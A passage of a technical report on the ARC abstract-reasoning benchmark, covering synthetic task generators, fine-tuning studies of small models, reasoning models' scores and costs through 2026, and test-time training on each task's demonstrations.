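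Machine learning worked when a person had narrowed the problem enough. One group took only tasks whose output is a cropped part of the input and trained a small decision tree for each task to predict the corners of the crop. This solved 7% of the hidden tasks. Three examples can be enough to choose between a few crops, but not between all possible rules.

People come to each task already favouring some of the rules that fit its examples, and training on many other tasks is a way to give a model similar preferences. Cole and Osman, of the MindsAI team, list what they believe their model learned this way: a preference for simple transformations that people find natural, a habit of checking a guess against the other pairs, and even the fact that grids come in pairs of input and output. Training on more tasks teaches the model which of the rules that fit the examples ARC's designers tend to mean,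 though the test task itself remains ambiguous.

### More examples of known rules

The easiest way to get more tasks is to transform existing ones, a method known as augmentation. A developer can rotate or flip every grid in a task (eight versions), swap the colours consistently and reorder the demonstrations. If black stays fixed, there are 9! ways to rearrange the other nine colours, so one task yields 8 × 362,880, or about 2.9 million, versions even before reordering. All of them require nearly the same idea, so augmentation adds very little variety of rules, but it can teach a model that colours are interchangeable labels and that no direction is special.

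That lesson is useful but sometimes false. Swapping colours 3 and 5 throughout the moving-cell task makes a cell of colour 5 move three steps, which replaces a simple rule with an arbitrary list of colours and distances. The transformation must also cover every pair in the task. In a task where objects fall to the bottom, rotating only one pair makes its objects fall sideways, which contradicts the other pairs. For this reason, Hodel rejected fixed augmentations as a way of making new examples for a given task.

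Hodel wrote a generator for each of ARC's 400 training tasks, a program that produces new examples of the task's rule. The generators, collectively called RE-ARC, randomly vary grid sizes, numbers of objects, shapes and colours wherever the rule seems to allow it. Each can make at least 10,000 different examples. A second program for each task, the verifier, independently computes the correct output, and Hodel discards examples on which the two programs disagree.

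The programmers who wrote these programs faced the same ambiguity, because a task's "true" rule is whatever its author had in mind, and a handful of examples does not show how far it extends. One original task has three pink boxes on a 15 by 15 cyan grid, and the solver must draw a green border around each box and fill its holes with yellow. Hodel lets the number of boxes, the colours and the grid size vary. Moffitt, who works at Google, considered this much variation too broad for testing programs written for the original puzzles. His ARC-GEN covers the same 400 tasks but stays close to the original grids, and it can reproduce every published example exactly.

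The rules behind RE-ARC's and ARC-GEN's examples differ a great deal in practice. Li and colleagues had written solution programs for about a quarter of the tasks. When Moffitt ran these programs on both sets, they solved all of ARC-GEN's examples but only 3.7% of RE-ARC's. The programs relied on features of the original grids staying constant, and Hodel let those features vary in RE-ARC. So a model trained on RE-ARC practises a more general version of each rule than one trained on ARC-GEN, and neither version is official.

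Generators can also produce tasks that nobody could solve. RE-ARC returns one example at a time, so a developer who assembles a task from independent draws may end up with demonstrations that leave out part of the rule. Suppose a rule treats red and blue objects differently and each example contains one colour, with equal chance. Three demonstrations will all show the same colour a quarter of the time, and in half of those cases the test input will have the other colour. One task in eight would therefore test behaviour that the demonstrations never showed. Cole and Osman warn that training on such tasks is harmful as well as wasteful. The model cannot infer the missing part of the rule from the examples, so it learns a default answer and carries this bias into other tasks. Their own generators err on the side of showing too much.

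Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *ARC-TGI* by generating whole tasks. Each of their 461 generators draws the demonstrations and the test pair together and rejects the set unless it meets conditions specific to that rule. The demonstrations must cover the variations that a solver needs, and the test input must not contain a colour or shape that appears nowhere else. The second condition would reject the first version of the moving-cell task, where the only 3 is in the test input. The team spent 14 months refining the generators by hand, inspecting samples and fixing what looked wrong. Language models drafted much of the code, which ran on the first try in 40% of cases. The collection covers 215 rules from ARC-AGI-1, 66 from ARC-AGI-2 and 180 from Mini-ARC, a simplified set on 5 by 5 grids.

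### New rules written by language models

All these generators re-create rules that people had already invented. Li and colleagues wanted new ones, and their system, BARC, grows them from a small stock of seeds. A seed is a hand-written Python file for one training task, with a description in English, a function that transforms an input grid into its output, and a function that generates suitable input grids. From 100 seeds, later 160, the pipeline works in stages:

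1. A language model reads several seed descriptions and writes a new one that mixes or alters their ideas.
2. The software finds the seeds whose descriptions are most similar, and a language model writes code for the new description with those seeds as a guide.
3. The software runs the new input generator and passes the grids through the new transformation to get outputs.

A program computes every output, so the pairs in a task always follow a definite rule, but the process doesn't guarantee that the rule can be inferred from them. The largest training collection, which also included examples from RE-ARC, contained 400,000 tasks.

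Li and colleagues used these tasks to compare two ways of answering. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, for direct generation, which means writing the output grid itself. They fine-tuned another copy for program induction, which means writing code for the rule and running it on the test input. Both copies learned from the same synthetic tasks, 100,000 of them in one experiment. On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, program induction then solved 18.8% and direct generation 15.3%.

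Program induction and direct generation solved mostly different tasks. To check that this was more than chance, the team trained many copies of each kind of model from different random starts, and only copies of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks. Program induction did better on counting and on rules with several steps, while direct generation did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Software can also detect when program induction has failed, because no program reproduces the demonstrations. The combined system therefore tries programs first and uses the direct answer only if none fits. It solved 26.5% of the tasks. With more data, far more programs and training on each test task's own demonstrations, it reached 56.75%, close to the average online worker's 60.2%. Chollet and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2024 competition,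 where the best system of either kind reached about 40% alone and every top score came from a combination.

A scaled-down version that fitted the contest's limits scored 36.5% on the public evaluation tasks and 19% on the private ones. The private tasks are harder, but the score fell by almost half, so the full system's 56.75% is a poor guide to how it would do on hidden tasks.

Li and colleagues also found that more synthetic tasks kept improving the models, while more seeds soon stopped helping. They suspect that each seed contributes a few basic concepts and that about a hundred seeds cover most of the concepts ARC uses. If so, the evaluation rules are new but share many concepts with the training rules. Using a stronger language model, GPT-4, to write the descriptions raised the score for program induction from 11.1% to 18.8%. The score for direct generation rose only from 13.5% to 15.3%,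 which is within the sampling error for 400 tasks.

"Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning" answers the objection that training on 400,000 puzzles cheats at a test of learning from few examples. It treats the 160 seeds as the real training data and the rest as computation, comparable to rehearsing in one's head. That is a fair account of the human labour, but remixing the seeds also relied on GPT-4 and its smaller relative, which had been trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet's definition of intelligence would count that training as experience. The models also differed from people in which tasks they solved. They beat the average H-ARC participant on the fifth of tasks that people found hardest, and did worse on the fifth that people found easiest. Some rules are short in Python but confusing to look at, while others are easy to see but take a long program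 to express.

### A test of what small models learn from more tasks

BARC's scores do not show whether a fine-tuned model learns how to find rules or only learns the specific rules it practised. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with the ARC-TGI generators. The researchers can test a model on new puzzles from a generator it trained on, on puzzles from the same generator with a different grid size, or on the original ARC tasks.

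They ran more than 1,000 training and evaluation runs on three models, each representing a different design:

- Qwen3-1.7B is a decoder-only model, the design of most chatbots, which reads the prompt and writes the answer as one continuous text.
- T5Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters, is an encoder-decoder model. One part reads the whole prompt at once and another writes the answer.
- Qwen1.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 14.3 billion parameters but uses only 2.7 billion for any one token.

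Much of the work went into finding good training settings, and the first search covered 624 configurations. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, mattered a great deal. The decoder-only model did best at the highest rate tried and the encoder-decoder at the lowest, so a wider search might have found better settings for both. LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, matched full fine-tuning on the decoder-only and mixture-of-experts models but halved the encoder-decoder's score.

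With the best settings, the models scored 54.4% (decoder-only), 32.8% (mixture-of-experts) and 21.1% (encoder-decoder) on new puzzles from rules they had trained on. Scores varied widely between rules. The decoder-only model solved more than 80% of the puzzles for about 50 of the 191 rules, the mixture-of-experts model for about 25 and the encoder-decoder for about 10, while scores on many rules stayed near zero.

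The team trained on 200 generators and raised the number of examples per generator in steps from 10 to 100. Rules that were easy with 10 examples mostly stayed easy, and hard ones mostly stayed hard even with 100, though some rules improved and others got worse as examples were added.

They then raised the number of generators from 60 to 193, with 50 training examples for each, and tested on the same 50 rules every time. The decoder-only model's score rose from 39.3% to 51.6%, the mixture-of-experts model's from 39.1% to 45.0%, and the encoder-decoder's from 7.5% to 13.0%. The decoder-only model improved on 19 of the 50 rules, and the other two on eight and seven. All 50 were among the training rules throughout, so the gains show that training on other rules helps a model with rules it already trains on, but not that variety helps with new rules.

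To test the effect of different grid sizes, the team kept 123 generators and split their puzzles into small grids, up to 15 by 15, and larger ones. The models were trained on one size and tested on both. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, with the results on trained rules and on original ARC tasks for comparison.

| Training and test | Decoder-only | Mixture-of-experts | Encoder-decoder |
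|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rules, fresh puzzles | 54.4 | 32.8 | 21.1 |
| Small grids, tested on small | 68.5 | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| Small grids, tested on large | 24.3 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| Large grids, tested on large | 65.0 | 42.4 | 33.9 |
| Large grids, tested on small | 51.4 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Original ARC tasks, best result | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.0 |

All three models lost most of their accuracy when they moved from small grids to large ones, although the rules were the same. They lost much less when they moved from large grids to small ones, and the encoder-decoder improved.

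The models may have learned what the small puzzles look like rather than the rule. Or they may have known the rule but written a few cells wrong, and under exact match a single wrong cell fails the whole grid. A model that writes each cell correctly 99.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get a 15 by 15 grid entirely right 64% of the time (0.998²²⁵) but a 30 by 30 grid only 17% of the time (0.998⁹⁰⁰). The decoder-only model scored 65% on large grids after training on them, so large grids are not simply beyond these models. But that training may have taught it the rules in a more general form, or only taught it to copy long grids accurately, and the scores don't show which.

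Scores fell most on the original ARC evaluation tasks, where the rules were new. The best results were 3.5%, 2.75% and 2.0%. All the published scores are multiples of 0.25%, which fits the 400 public evaluation tasks, so the best model solved 14. These figures overstate performance because each is the highest from several checkpoints (saved stages of training). The decoder-only model scored 0.25% after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), 3.5% after 25 and 2.5% after 30, so longer training on the known rules did not steadily improve performance on new ones.

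The team also tried asking for a program instead of a grid. This raised the decoder-only model's score from 44.3% to 52.3% on trained rules and the mixture-of-experts model's from 33.7% to 59.0%, which agrees with BARC's finding that the answer format changes what a model can solve. The encoder-decoder rose from 0.0% to 16.1%, but the 0.0% is suspicious because the same model had reached 21.1% on grids in the main experiment, with more thorough tuning. The difference between formats therefore partly reflects how well the team had tuned for each one.

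Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to four raised the decoder-only model's score from 36.7% to 51.9% and the mixture-of-experts model's from 20.1% to 30.6%. The encoder-decoder's score fell from 43.6% to 23.4%, possibly because it handles longer prompts poorly. A single pair excludes very few rules, so the one-demonstration scores are surprisingly high for models inferring rules from scratch. More likely, one pair was often enough for a model to recognise a rule it had learned in training.

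The study has important limits, most of which Nishat and colleagues state. It tests only one model of each design, and the three models also differ in size, earlier training and the length of text they can handle, so the results cannot be used to rank the designs. The team did not repeat runs from different random starts, and used the same held-out 5% of puzzles to choose the settings and to report the best scores. The original ARC tasks differ from the training puzzles in difficulty as well as in their rules, so the fall from 54.4% to 3.5% does not isolate the effect of new rules. Testing on ARC-TGI generators left out of training would have isolated it better. The team's software supports that test, but the study does not report one.

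### Why more rules do not always help

BARC's direct generator solved 15% of the same 400 evaluation tasks that these small models failed on, before any adaptation to the individual test tasks. BARC's model was more than four times as large as the decoder-only model and trained on many thousands of machine-written rules instead of fewer than 200. Nobody has varied these two factors separately on this test. Cole and Osman have weak evidence that size matters. Without any adaptation at test time, a large model trained on a tenth of their data solved 10 of the 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while a smaller one trained on all of it solved 5. With so few tasks solved, that difference could easily be due to chance.

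Nguyen and Trinh tested the effect of variety more directly, on ARC-AGI-2. They built 12,000 rules by recombining the operations of a small programming language, without using a language model. To limit ambiguity, they kept a rule only if its outputs on a fixed set of grids differed from those of every other rule. They kept a task only if each of the closest rival rules failed on at least two of its six pairs, and if 12 simple shortcuts, such as cropping or copying an earlier output, all failed to solve it. This gave 95,993 tasks.

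Nguyen and Trinh fine-tuned NVARC's contest-winning model on additional tasks and tested it on the hidden semi-private tasks. Without this fine-tuning, the model averaged 28.96% over four runs. Fine-tuning on the 1,920 real records raised the average to 31.72% over 22 runs. A model fine-tuned on the real records and the whole synthetic collection scored 28.61% in one run. Scores for identical setups vary by about two points between runs, so this single result is weak evidence. However, Nguyen and Trinh also tried several other mixtures of real and synthetic tasks, and none scored above the average of the model fine-tuned on real tasks alone.

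Another of their experiments reproduced, on a larger model, the gap that Nishat and colleagues found. They trained the model on 36,000 tasks generated by 72 short programs. Its accuracy on new tasks from the same programs rose from 14 of 240 to 148 of 240, but on real evaluation tasks it went from 9 of 47 test inputs to 8.

Synthetic data may still help despite these results. NVARC's model had already trained on 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic, so the new tasks may have added little. The new tasks also looked different from ARC tasks. Every input contained six colours and a colour key along its border, and the output had the same shape as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Each new task applied one rule in a fixed order of steps, whereas ARC-AGI-2 tasks often combine rules that affect one another. Training on such tasks can bias a model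 towards the wrong kind of rule, even when each task fully determines its own rule.

Fine-tuning can also train the wrong skill. Nguyen and Trinh took Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, and trained it on 37,201 examples to write the grid immediately. It scored 2.08% on the semi-private tasks, about the same as the original model with its reasoning switched off. They then trained the model on 1,036 of its own chains of reasoning that had ended in the right grid. On the 172 public test inputs, the number it got right in a single attempt rose from 57 to 63, but the training data included reasoning about 61 of the 120 tasks in that set. The complete system's score later rose from 26.81% to 44.03% on the semi-private tasks, and Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of that gain to how their software used the twelve hours of computing time.

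## Zero-shot models: from direct answers to long reasoning

Zero-shot models have moved from answering at once to reasoning at length, and their best scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from about 5% in 2024 to 98.5% in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B, the open model Nguyen and Trinh worked on, solves about 2% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks when it has to write the grid immediately. When it could reason first, it got a third of the public test inputs right in a single attempt, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 42.4%.

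### A grid as a string of tokens

A language model reads and writes a single sequence of tokens. The test input of the mirror puzzle might reach it like this, with a slash for each line break:

```
7 0 0 / 7 8 0 / 0 0 9
```

A person looking at the grid sees the two 7s, one above the other, as one object, but they are four positions apart in the token sequence. In a grid *w* cells wide, a cell's right-hand neighbour is the next token, but the cell below it comes *w* + 1 tokens later, counting the line break. At the maximum width of 30, that is 31 tokens. JSON also uses commas and brackets, which increase the distance to 62 if every character is a token.

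A language model can compare any two tokens in its prompt, however far apart they are, but it has to work out which earlier token sits directly above the current one, and that depends on the grid's width. A horizontal line is a run of the same digit, whereas a vertical line is a digit that recurs at regular intervals among others. Turning a puzzle on its side can therefore make it harder or easier for a model, though it makes little difference to a person.

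The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can make this worse. Many tokenisers merge neighbouring digits, so `700` may become one token, and the model then has to know that this token stands for three cells. Putting spaces or commas between the digits usually prevents the merging.

The model writes its answer in the same order, starting with the top-left cell, and cannot go back to correct a cell. Suppose the rule is to output the most common shape in the input. The first token of the answer is the corner of that shape, so the model must find and count all the shapes before it writes anything. The first line break then fixes the width of the output. A model that answers directly does a fixed amount of computation per token, however hard the puzzle, and in a task like this nearly all of the difficulty comes before the first token.

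### What changing the format did

Researchers first tried to help models by presenting the puzzles differently. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, who solved 91% of them. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 52%.

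With a bare prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 had solved 19% or 25% of the puzzles, depending on the temperature. Mitchell and colleagues added detailed instructions and one solved puzzle, and its score rose to 33% at both temperatures. (They call this one-shot prompting, but the model's weights don't change, so this report still counts it as zero-shot.) A poor prompt therefore explains some of GPT-4's failures, but even with the better prompt it scored 58 points below people. Its score also varied widely by concept, from 60% on puzzles about top and bottom to 13% on puzzles that require extracting an object.

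Mitchell and colleagues then tested the objection that people see a picture while the model gets only digits. They gave GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the 48 simplest puzzles, with a separate image for each grid. It solved 25% with no solved puzzle in the prompt and 23% with one, compared with 69% for GPT-4 on the text versions and 95% for people. It solved 16 puzzles with at least one of the two prompts, but only seven with both.

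GPT-4V probably did poorly with images because it could not read them accurately. It could not reliably transcribe a grid from a picture, so the researchers asked it only to describe its output grid in words. An answer with the right rule but a wrong description counted as a failure. The 25% therefore measures image reading at least as much as reasoning, and it applies to a model from 2023.

In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), Xu, Li and colleagues kept the grids as text but used a separate program to find the objects in each grid, and gave GPT-4 a list of them instead of the raw cells. This nearly doubled the number of tasks it solved. They also wrote puzzles with single-row grids, where neighbouring cells are always neighbouring tokens, and GPT models did better on those than on ordinary ARC tasks. Both results suggest that serialisation was an obstacle. However,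 listing the objects already settles which cells belong together, which is often a large part of the puzzle.

### Two years of low scores

Better formats did not bring early models near human scores. Xu, Li and colleagues tested GPT models on 50 ARC tasks that were easier than most, since an existing search program could solve all of them. In one of their set-ups, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved three and GPT-4 solved five. Galanti and Baron (2024), in *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models*, ran four open models on the same 50 tasks. None solved more than two, even though a task counted as solved if one of three tries succeeded and the table reports the best of three ways of encoding the colours.

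They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which adds a solved puzzle with its reasoning written out for the model to imitate. It made almost no difference. One version of Code Llama went from solving two tasks to one, another went from one to two, and Mixtral, a larger open model, stayed at two. Xu, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fell from three to two and GPT-4 rose from five to nine. Small differences out of 50 mean little, but these results gave no sign of how much written reasoning would later help.

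GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. ARC Prize found in June 2025 that models answering without extended reasoning were still at that level. xAI's Grok 3 scored 5.5% at 0.9 cents per task, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4% at 0.8 cents, and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Nano scored zero at 0.2 cents. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick both scored zero. Newer models had by then improved at many other things, but not at writing an ARC grid directly.

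### The o3 result

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that the o3 preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in one run and 88% in a second run with far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the second run cost $20,000 per task, while Vahdati and colleagues estimate $4,500. OpenAI never sold this version, so every estimate depends on an assumed price. By Chollet and colleagues' figures, spending 100 times as much halved the number of failed tasks from 24 to 12.

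According to The Decoder, Chollet called these results "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He had long argued that making models larger would not solve ARC, and he saw o3 as a different kind of system because it adapts to each task while working on it.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training set. The rules permit this, and the model had still not seen the semi-private tasks. But it means that the most famous "zero-shot" result on ARC came from a fine-tuned model, in the sense used here. OpenAI did not publish a score for the same model without that training, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 76 points depended on it.

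ARC data alone was probably not the main cause. BARC's direct generator was trained on 100,000 ARC-like puzzles, several hundred times as many as the public training set contains, but it solved only 15% of the public evaluation tasks. It was a much smaller model than o3, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training on puzzles does not raise a model's score from 5% to 76% unless the model can also reason.

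On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3, a different model from the preview, scored 6.5% at its high setting, at $0.83 per task. The best model ARC Prize listed in June 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, scored 8.6% at $1.93 per task. So the gains of December 2024 did not immediately carry over to the harder tasks.

### Why long reasoning helps

A reasoning model that starts the mirror puzzle with the mistaken column rule can test it on both demonstrations, find that it fails on the second, and switch to a left-right flip before writing any of its answer. A model that answers directly has to pick the right rule without testing it first.

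Writing out its reasoning also gives the model more computation. Each token is another pass through the network, so a hard puzzle can get thousands of passes before the model writes the first cell of the answer. The model can store intermediate results in its text, such as the position of each object or the number of shapes of each colour. This helps to offset the problems caused by serialisation, because the model can write for itself the list of objects and coordinates that Xu, Li and colleagues had to supply. It can also draft the output and count its rows before giving its final answer.

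The chain-of-thought answers of 2023 and 2024 contained little such checking. Galanti and Baron reproduce Mixtral's reasoning on a puzzle where a block moves down by one row. Mixtral wrote that each row shifts to the right, worked out the first row that way, and then gave a grid in which the block had moved down. The grid was correct, but it contradicted the rule and the worked row, and Mixtral never compared them. Mixtral was imitating the form of an explanation, but developers trained later reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which favours reasoning that catches mistakes.

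ARC Prize's figures from June 2025 show the effect of reasoning at roughly equal cost. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting for 1 cent per task. The full Grok 3 answered directly and scored 5.5% for 0.9 cents.

The comparison for Qwen3.8-27B is stronger in one respect, because the weights are the same with reasoning on and off. But a model trained to reason may be unusually bad at answering without it, so the gap between 2% and 42.4% probably overstates how much reasoning helps.

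A model that reasons this way checks its rule by writing more text, so it can miscopy a row and accept a wrong rule. Software that runs a program on the demonstrations cannot make this error. Checking against the demonstrations cannot distinguish between two rules that both fit every pair.

### Reasoning effort, score and cost

Most commercial reasoning models have a setting for how long they may think, and ARC Prize tests several levels of the same model. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page, for a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in July 2026, gives these scores on the semi-private tasks:

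| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

More effort gave 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-2, perhaps because easy tasks need only a short chain of reasoning, while tasks that combine several rules leave more to work out and check. The gains also shrink with each increase in effort. ARC Prize says this flattening is typical of reasoning systems, and the best models have little left to gain. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) page lists Anthropic's model at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max, a difference of two or three tasks out of 120.

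Results at adjacent reasoning settings differ partly by chance. ARC Prize lists which public ARC-AGI-2 tasks DeepSeek's model solved at each setting, ordered by the tasks' arbitrary identifiers. Of the first 30, the model solved 11 at low, 18 at high and 18 at max, but the high and max runs each solved three tasks that the other missed. It failed nine tasks at every setting. Picking out the correct answers from the high and max runs would raise the total from 18 to 21, which is why running a model many times in parallel can raise its score, though the cost rises in proportion to the number of runs.

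In June 2025 o3-pro, OpenAI's more expensive version of o3, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $7.55 per task, while o3 scored 6.5% at a ninth of the cost. The difference is only about two tasks, but there is no sign that the higher price improved the result.

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen sharply. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task, which Vahdati and colleagues calculate was 390 times cheaper than o3. They add that most of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel rather than from cheaper reasoning steps. By the end of July 2026 DeepSeek's model scored 89.0% at 2 cents per task. The o3 preview had reached about the same score at $4,500 or more per task, more than 200,000 times as much.

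### Scores in late 2026

The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose about as fast as those on ARC-AGI-1 had a year earlier. The table gives ARC Prize's figures for selected models. The two figures from early 2026 and before, which include the Gemini model's, come from ARC Prize's leaderboard as Vahdati and colleagues recorded it. A dash means that ARC Prize's results overview lists no cost.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
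|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | — |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | — |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | — |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | — |

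The leading models are closed, so customers can use them only through the maker's service. GPT-6.2 is ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon by two tasks out of 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, an open-weight model that anyone can download, scored 61.4% in July, above the 54.2% that Vahdati and colleagues record for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best commercial model seven months earlier. Running the DeepSeek model costs 4 cents per task, or about $5 for the whole semi-private set. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% in October, and Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single powerful machine, scored 42.4% in August. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, also from October, scored only 1.9%.

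ARC-AGI-1 leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Ten entries on ARC Prize's page, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, score exactly 98.5%, which means each missed the equivalent of one and a half of the 100 semi-private tasks. They may all have failed on the same test inputs, in which case those puzzles are most likely ambiguous or contain an error.

Vahdati and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that all kinds of system score two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and that this showed a fundamental limit on combining rules. The leading models no longer have such a large drop, and GPT-6.2 scores less than three points lower on ARC-AGI-2. Weaker models such as Qwen3.8-27B still drop sharply, from 87.5% to 42.4%, so the gap seems to reflect how advanced a model is rather than a permanent limit of language models.

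### Does "zero-shot" still fit?

Outsiders cannot confirm that the leading commercial models have had no ARC-specific training, and there are reasons to doubt that they have had none. OpenAI disclosed such training for the o3 preview. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code without being told it. The Decoder reports that AI companies now tune their systems to ARC's logic, but it does not name a company or describe how.

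The term "zero-shot" also covers models with very different preparation. A model's training data may have included a few public ARC tasks from web pages. Its developers may have deliberately included the 1,000 public training tasks, or rewarded it for solving thousands of synthetic ones by reasoning. During the test, all of these models would receive a prompt and produce a grid with no change to their weights. "Zero-shot" therefore reliably describes how ARC Prize runs the test, but not how the model was trained beforehand.

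Hidden tasks solve only part of the problem. A model can't have memorised the answers to tasks it has never seen, so a score of 95.8% requires it to find rules for new puzzles. But it may have learned from practice which kinds of rule ARC's designers favour, as the MindsAI team believe their own model did. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a score should be discounted for such practice, but nobody can make that correction until the companies publish how much practice their models had.

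Models with similar scores on the grid puzzles may have different abilities, judging by their results on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, a gap of about three tasks. On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small 2.55%. This pattern could arise if Inkling 2 Small had specialised training on grid puzzles or lacked practice at acting over many steps, which only the games require, or if Sonnet 5.5 had specialised training on games.

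## Training on the test task's own demonstrations

Test-time training updates a model's weights on a task's own demonstrations before the model answers. Cole and Osman brought the method to ARC, and an early version of their system won a contest in 2023. Chollet and colleagues report that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The winners of both the 2024 and 2025 contests used test-time training.

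### Turning demonstrations into practice questions

The mirror puzzle from the first section has two demonstrations, so a solver can hide the output of one and try to work it out from the other:

```
Shown                    Asked

1 0 0      0 0 1         5 5 0      ? ? ?
0 2 0  ->  0 2 0         0 4 0  ->  ? ? ?
3 0 0      0 0 3         0 0 6      ? ? ?
```

The task file includes the answer, so the software can check the model's attempt. A model that follows the column rule will leave the 6 on the right. Training on this question lowers the probability of that answer and raises the probability of the correct grid, which has the 6 on the left. Swapping the two demonstrations gives another question. A task with three demonstrations gives six questions, because any of the three can be the question and the other two can appear in either order.

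Six questions are very few, so the software also makes transformed copies. Turning every grid above a quarter-turn clockwise gives this:

```
Shown                    Asked

3 0 1      0 0 0         0 0 5      ? ? ?
0 2 0  ->  0 2 0         0 4 5  ->  ? ? ?
0 0 0      3 0 1         6 0 0      ? ? ?
```

Rotating the grids by 90 degrees changes the left-right flip into a top-bottom flip, but the question is still fair because the demonstration is rotated in the same way. The eight rotations and reflections expand six questions to 48, and consistent colour swaps can supply as many more as needed. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) uses at most 250 questions per task.

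Updating every weight of a large model for each puzzle would be slow and take a lot of memory. Most teams therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix *W*:

> new weights = W + A × B

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. *A* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. If the rank *r* is 32, *A* and *B* hold about 262,000 numbers in total, or 1.6% as many as *W*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together form an adapter.

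After a few dozen training steps, the model answers the real test input. The software usually gives the model several transformed versions of the task and reverses the transformation on each answer. It then discards the adapter and starts the next task from the original weights.

### Why this is not training on the answers

Test-time training updates the model's weights using only the demonstration pairs that the task gives to every solver, and a zero-shot model receives the same pairs in its prompt. The correct output for the test input is never used in training, and the developers do not find out what the hidden tasks are. These restrictions answer the common complaint that test-time training invalidates the test, as training on test data normally does.

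The choice of settings is a more realistic source of bias. Akyürek and colleagues tuned their learning rate and training time on 80 public evaluation tasks, and acknowledge that this may have inflated their results on that set. They also note that their base model may have been trained on copies of the public tasks from the web. Testing on hidden tasks largely avoids both problems.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

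Akyürek and colleagues used the same 80 tasks, 20 from each of four difficulty levels, to test the parts of the procedure. They started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles. It solved 5% of the tasks without test-time training and 29% with it. They then changed one part at a time:

| Change to the procedure | Loss, as a share of the full score |
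|---|---|
| No rotations, reflections or colour swaps | 55% |
| Practise on single pairs, with no demonstrations shown | 38% |
| One shared adapter for all tasks | 24% |
| Train only on the held-out output | 10% |

(The paper gives the first three losses as 16, 11 and 7 tasks, but its percentages work only if these are percentage points.)

Training on single pairs probably works badly because the transformed copies of a puzzle can contradict each other. Without other demonstrations in the input, some copies of the mirror puzzle would teach the model to flip grids left to right and others to flip them top to bottom, and the model would have no way to tell which flip to apply. Including the other demonstrations shows it which one is needed.

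A shared adapter has a similar problem, because ARC tasks all look alike to the model and what it learns from one puzzle can interfere with another. But Akyürek and colleagues found that a shared adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly language-based reasoning tasks. The instructions there clearly distinguish the tasks, and training on one task often helps with a related one.

The smallest drop in the table, about two tasks out of 80, comes from training the model to predict only the held-out output and not the demonstrations' outputs as well. A drop that small could be chance. Everyone leaves the first demonstration's output out of the training loss, because nobody could infer it without an example.

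### Finding likely grids

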